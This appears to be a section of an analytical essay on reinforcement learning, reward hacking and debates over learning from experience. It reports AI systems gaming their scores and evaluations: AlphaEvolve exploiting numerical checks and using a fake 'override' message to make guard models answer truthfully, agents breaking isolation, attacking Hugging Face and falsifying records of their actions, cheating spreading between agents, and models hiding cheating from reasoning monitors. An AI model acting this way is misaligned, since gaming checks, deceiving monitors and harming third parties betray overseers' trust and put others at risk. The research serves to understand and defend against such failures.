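TASTE didn't test what training on automatically checked tasks contributed, and Fable 5 might have been a worse judge without that training. None of these studies tested this directly. That would mean training one model only on such tasks, then having people compare the reports, designs and plans it produced before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

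## What happens when the score can be raised without doing the task?

A search keeps whatever scores best. If the score has a flaw, a candidate that exploits it can outscore every candidate that does the task properly. This is called reward hacking, and it becomes more likely as a system searches harder. AlphaGo Zero's method gets its strength from search, so using it with a flawed score is dangerous.

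Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw and gets the top score. The chance that at least one of n candidates does so is 1 − 0.9999^n.

| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 25,600 | 92% |

TTT-Discover made 25,600 attempts at each problem. Someone who tested its scoring program on even 1,000 candidates would probably have missed a flaw this rare.

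Random errors in the score do less harm than exploits. Suppose a score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The top scorer among ten candidates then has a true quality about 1.1 standard deviations above average, and the top scorer among 25,600 is about 2.9 above. The score overstates the quality of both, but more search still finds better candidates. An exploit gets its score regardless of quality, so once the search finds one with the maximum possible score, no candidate that does the task can beat it.

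Training then makes the exploit common. When a rewarded answer is rare, GRPO reinforces it strongly, whether the model solved the problem or cheated. If a task is too hard for any honest attempt to succeed, training can reinforce only cheating.

In Go, a program can't raise its score without doing the task, because winning under the rules is the whole goal. Even the programs that exploited KataGo's blind spots had to win their games. AlphaGo Zero could therefore train for 40 days without learning to raise its score by any means other than winning.

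### Programs that exploited their checks

AlphaEvolve exploited the scoring program on the first mathematical problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave it. The task was to find a function that made certain integrals as large as possible, and the program estimated those integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score.

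A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve by measuring its height at 100 points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else gets an estimated area of 1, although its true area is 0. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which had worked well on similar problems.

They tightened other checks by calculating more exactly. For the uncertainty inequality, they compared a fast check using rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one using exact fractions. In another problem, AlphaEvolve looked for the largest solid object that could pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so the team counted only the parts of the object that were certain to stay inside the corridor. This guaranteed a volume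 of at least 1.81, and they estimated the true volume at 1.84.

Language models were easier to exploit than numerical checks. In one game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. The programs learned to phrase questions so that the model revealed the function. The team then limited the model to answering yes or no, which stopped the leak, but it often answered harder questions incorrectly.

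In one logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve had to find a way to question three guards, some of whom might lie, and identify the door that hid $110. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Because the guards' mistakes still kept a correct strategy from getting full marks, the search moved on to a message telling the guards that an override had suspended their roles and that they must answer truthfully. This message earned the full $110 without solving the puzzle.

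### A learned judge under long training

A fixed rule can't determine whether an answer to a general question is helpful, so DeepSeek trained the released R1 model on such questions using a reward model that had learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, as a precaution, another language model compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference. DeepSeek also kept the lengths of the better and worse answers similar overall, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to prefer long ones.

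The model being trained still learned to exploit the reward model. In DeepSeek's example, the reward kept rising during training while the model's performance on programming-contest problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. A reward model probably becomes less reliable as training continues, because the model being trained starts to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

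Learning to cheat on one task can also affect a model's behaviour on others. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes a 2025 finding by Anthropic that models that discovered how to cheat in its own coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated situations.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to break into software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

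The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. The software weakness they were supposed to use didn't allow a break-in. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret answer to any of the tasks. They were reluctant to submit it because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the answer alone would have earned a pass.

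Agents then spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Some deliberately ended their own attempts so that the others could learn more about the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, not stealing answers.

The evidence for this motive is the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal the causes of their behaviour. METR had about 1,300 long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although those analysing agents were often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But they did try to falsify records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs, all of them from small tests.

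The agents pursued a passing score even though this was an evaluation and they weren't being trained on it. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

Some agents also seem to have copied one another. Redwood Research quotes one that recognised the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Redwood suggests that training agents to work in teams may have taught them to copy their peers even when the peers misbehave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking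 for ways to cheat, so the board may have given them more of an excuse to cheat than a motive.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A controlled experiment can separate these explanations by giving similar agents different information about their teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did this with programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

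The table shows results from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat, in nearly every case rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A cheat first accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

Some agents cheated without seeing an example. In teams whose shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the sentence.

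An accepted cheat may both suggest to agents that cheating is allowed and show them how to do it. In experiments that changed only the label and kept the code the same, agents copied cheats more often when they were labeled as accepted, which suggests that permission matters. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, perhaps because these showed them how to pass.

Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, even when the record for that problem was empty. On the new problem, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen a cheat accepted. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

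Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, with each agent seeing the work of six neighbours. On one of two problems, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates could be quite different in ordinary work.

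The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the cheating spread only through what the agents read. Evolutionary search similarly shows the language model high-scoring earlier programs by design, so that it can build on them. If one of those programs scored well without doing the task, later attempts will probably copy it.

### Remedies and their limits

An exact checker works best when the goal can be stated precisely, as in a Lean proof. It may be too slow to run on every candidate, so a search can run a quick check on all of them and a strict one on only the highest-scoring ones. In a search for polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues sampled each candidate at a limited number of points, then tested the results at more points. But if the search has learned to exploit the quick check, the strict one may reject everything it found.

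Another remedy is held-out tests, which the search never uses. Private tests exposed evolved programs that had overfitted to the public tests. Georgiev and colleagues saw a related failure when they asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile square grids of any size but scored it only on sizes that were perfect squares. One program was optimal on all of those sizes but erratic on other sizes.

Vaid recommends accepting an agent's work only after it passes hidden tests. But repeated use weakens these tests. If each exploit has a 1% chance of passing, and developers test 100 different ones and keep any that pass, the chance of accepting at least one is 63%. Agents may also try to discover what the hidden tests contain, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

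Several judges are harder to fool than one if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of cheats independently, only 0.1% will get past all three. If they all miss the same cheats, 10% will still get past. Language models can miss the same errors. When Taşaltı and colleagues planted errors in mathematical reasoning, three different models approved the altered solutions about as often as the originals.

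A good judge also can't undo the effect of a cheat that other agents have already seen. Vaid's AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents helped more when they came early. After a warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat that the record marked as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Stopping training early limits how far a model can learn to exploit a flawed score. To know when to stop, developers need a second measure that shows when real performance starts to fall, as the programming problems did for DeepSeek. Stopping also gives up any real improvement that further training would have brought. AlphaGo Zero gained much of its strength from running its training loop for a long time, which is safe only if the score stays reliable.

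Developers can also penalise cheating when they detect it, but a model may learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating in coding tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's output part of the reward and trained the model heavily on that reward, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing down its intention to do so.

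Models may learn to hide cheating even when the reward doesn't depend on their written reasoning. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to conceal cheating although training penalised only their final actions, and the concealment carried over to new tasks.

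## Who expects the loop to carry over, and on what grounds?

Researchers who know these results still make very different forecasts. Some expect learning from experience to replace human data, and others expect language models plus reinforcement learning to be enough. Sceptics argue that a reward carries too little information, or that a model talking to itself has nothing to correct it.

### Does human data set a ceiling?

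David Silver led the AlphaGo Zero project, and Richard Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own experience:

- Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model.
- That data can't contain new theorems or scientific discoveries, because nobody has made them yet.
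- If people judge a model's actions in advance, the model can't learn strategies that the judges undervalue. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling".
- Further progress therefore needs data that improves as the agent does, and interaction with the world can provide it.

They would reward an action for its measured consequences instead of a judge's opinion of it. A fitness assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can still supply the reward if they report on results. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess.

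The point about judges is strong, since a backgammon expert of the 1980s would have marked down the opening move that TD-Gammon later showed to be better. But human data limits only a system that does nothing but imitate it. AlphaGo Master started from human games and still surpassed top professionals. Silver and Sutton's main recent example, AlphaProof, also started from human work. By their account, it began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

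Using measured rewards also brings back some human judgement. A student's Spanish exam results can rise without the student learning to speak the language, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback gradually adjust what the system rewards. This works only if users notice the problem, and Silver and Sutton concede that it doesn't guarantee a well-chosen goal.

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach. According to Fortune (2026), it was formed in November 2025. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, and that he is betting on reinforcement learning instead. The stated aim is a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

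*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Three of the new cofounders worked with David Silver on AlphaStar. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing. The funding and hires show that investors and researchers take the idea seriously, but they aren't evidence that it works.

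The main objection to starting without human data is that trial and error needs some successes to reinforce. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. Random play was enough to start AlphaGo Zero only because every game of Go has a winner.

Pretraining gives language models their first successes in reinforcement learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes an extra stage, called mid-training, that developers now add when pretraining isn't enough. Ordinary web text contains few examples of an agent using tools over many steps, so during mid-training the model learns to predict text that resembles such work. Reinforcement learning starts once the model succeeds often enough.

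Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, also defends pretraining as a base for reinforcement learning. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) compares human data to the fossil fuels that powered civilisation until it could build renewable energy. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that animals, which may seem to learn without such a base, also start with one. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) quotes him as saying that "animals have this outer loop of evolution". On this view, a newborn animal already has the results of a very long search.

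Silver and Sutton's argument would be much weaker if models that learned only from human text and human judges clearly surpassed the best experts at making discoveries. Ineffable's narrower bet would look wrong if its systems needed human text before they could do anything useful outside simulations.

### Are language models plus reinforcement learning enough?

The Decoder reports that Adam Brown of Google DeepMind is among the researchers who think language models can still progress much further, and that many at Anthropic and OpenAI agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described reinforcement learning as "a new focus of scaling", in a passage quoted by Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). His remark describes what companies are doing and does not claim that it will be enough.

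Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, made the stronger claim in a May 2025 interview with Patel. They argued that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work within about five years, given enough of the right data. A pretrained model can already do parts of most office jobs, and reinforcement learning can make it reliable at tasks that developers can score. White-collar work is valuable enough that companies could afford to collect training tasks for one job after another.

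According to this argument, developers could train a model on each kind of work separately, so skills wouldn't have to spread from checkable tasks to other work. The argument predicts that automation will advance as training tasks become available, without a new way of learning. The rise in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index fits that prediction but doesn't confirm it, since the developers may also have changed their algorithms.

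Patel himself is less optimistic. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), he doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data, and thinks developers have mostly given them more varied and better data. Douglas and Bricken could accept this, since they expect companies to pay for the data.

The harder problem is work for which nobody can collect the data in advance. A new employee learns a company's customers and habits on the job, while a model with fixed weights has to rely on notes and whatever fits in its input. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation. The Decoder reports that he sees continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces. Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation.

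If agents still failed at a job after extensive training on realistic examples of it, that would be strong evidence against Douglas and Bricken's claim. The claim would also be less plausible if the next large gains came only from systems that keep changing their weights while they work.

### Is the signal too thin?

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is like "sucking supervision through a straw". He was criticizing its credit assignment, since one final score has to guide every token. But he called earlier methods "much worse" because they only imitated people, and said reinforcement learning can find solutions that no person would.

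Patel and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord have turned this complaint into a calculation. If a model passes a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits.

A fair coin toss gives one bit of information. When 1% of attempts pass, a pass gives 6.6 bits because it is surprising, while a failure gives only 0.0145 bits because the model was almost certain to fail. The average per attempt is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

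The last column shows what the model would learn from seeing the answer instead, if there is only one correct answer.

| Share of attempts that pass | Bits from a verdict | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

A model therefore learns least from verdicts on the tasks it most needs to learn. Attempts are also long, so the information in each verdict is spread over many tokens. In the essay published by Oxford AIGI, Ord estimates that a model gets about 3 bits from each token of text during most of pretraining. A verdict on a reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a verdict on an agent's task that takes a million tokens gives at most 0.000001, about a three-millionth of the pretraining figure.

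The right-or-wrong verdicts on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Its base model had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each is more than eight million times as much information. Yet DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose about fivefold. The number of bits is evidently a poor guide to how much a model's performance can improve.

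*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that RL can work because every verdict concerns success at the task itself, whereas most of what pretraining teaches has little to do with any particular task. A strong base model also needs only a small change. If it knows 1,000 ways to approach a type of problem, ten bits are enough to single out the best one, but learning a language from scratch would take far more. This fits the pass@k results, in which training mostly made models more reliable at solutions they could already find.

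The essay also points out that reinforcement learning beats repeated training on a model's own successful answers, even though such training gives a signal on every token. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those answers itself, so the only outside information in them comes from the check that selected them.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, not measurements, and that some bits are worth more than others. For example, knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He therefore expects reinforcement learning to produce great skill in the areas that developers train, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4. Large gains across many fields after training in only a few would count against this prediction.

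Karpathy warns that if a language model scores every step of an attempt to make up for a thin signal, training soon finds answers that fool this judge. He recalls a model that began to earn perfect scores in mathematics. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. Developers can teach the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will wrongly accept other answers. Karpathy guesses that this kind of training may work for 10 or 20 updates to the model, but not for 100 or 1,000.

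### Will more attempts cost too much?

Developers can make up for a thin signal with more attempts if they have enough computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3 to estimate how much they would need. Letting a model think 100 times longer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training.

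The early increases were cheap because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. The table counts the computation for pretraining as 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row brings a similar gain, but the compute required rises steeply once reinforcement learning uses as much as pretraining. A chart from xAI suggests that its model Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord wrote in November 2025 that there might be "another jump or two" before further scaling required much more compute. After that, he expected most gains to come from longer thinking, which users pay for each time they use the model.

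Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little evidence for this slope. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis of its original chart, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study, at a much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in training. If that held for the largest models, the improvement that Ord estimated would take 10,000 times more training would take about 100 times more.

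Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold. At the fastest estimated rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI notes that the trend may slow, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

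Ord and Epoch AI both think that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer reasoning. Epoch AI also accepts that more thinking is often the cheaper way to solve a problem the model is already capable of solving, but adds that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that no amount of thinking would have solved before.

Agents have improved a great deal since Ord's forecast, so a thin training signal hasn't stopped progress. It is harder to tell whether he was right about how much compute that progress takes, because the leading developers don't publish how much reinforcement learning they use. The best evidence against him would be a recent training curve that has a labelled compute axis and rises much faster than o3's.

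### Does language lack a game tree?

The rules of Go determine everything about the game, so a program can discover something new by searching further, without more data. Mathematics is similar, because the axioms determine what follows from them. In most other subjects, computation can't make up for missing evidence. For example, it can't show whether a new drug works if the existing evidence doesn't settle the question.

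*Self-Play By Analogy*, a forum essay from before the first reasoning models, uses this difference to argue against self-play in language. It compares a model that learns from its own output to an isolated group of people. If the group plays chess, bad strategies lose and good ones spread, so its members should end up playing much like strong players elsewhere. But if the group only talks, nothing keeps its language close to the one spoken outside, and it gradually develops a dialect.

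The group's beliefs may also drift. People who discuss politics only with those who agree with them tend to become more extreme, partly because they keep hearing arguments for one side. The essay predicts that a model trained on its own talk would become more consistent but not more accurate, though the author is very unsure about this.

These are analogies, not experiments, but R-Zero's decline after three rounds of marking its own answers is consistent with them. Karpathy describes a related problem, which is that ChatGPT seems to tell only about three jokes. Each answer looks fine alone, but together they cover a tiny part of what people might write, and he expects a model that keeps training on such output to get worse.

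The essay's remedy is contact with the world, and Silver and Sutton agree. They write that without it an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An agent trained on expert answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and it would have needed experiments to get beyond them. The optimists and the forum sceptic therefore agree that an agent needs contact with the world, but they still disagree about how much correction the world can supply.

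Language models now get more correction than the essay assumed. They can run code, check proofs in Lean, look up documents and act in simulated workplaces. Each of these can expose a mistake even when it fits the model's other beliefs. But each tool catches only the kinds of mistakes it checks for. For example, a test can show that a program gives the right output, but not that anybody needs the program.

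Physical experiments can answer questions that computers can't, but they take time. Silver and Sutton point out that trials of even an AI-designed drug can't be finished overnight, and that such delays may slow AI self-improvement.

The forum argument would fail if a model kept improving for dozens of rounds on open-ended questions while marking its own answers, with no tools, documents or people to correct it. MM-Zero improved over five rounds, which is too few to settle the matter.
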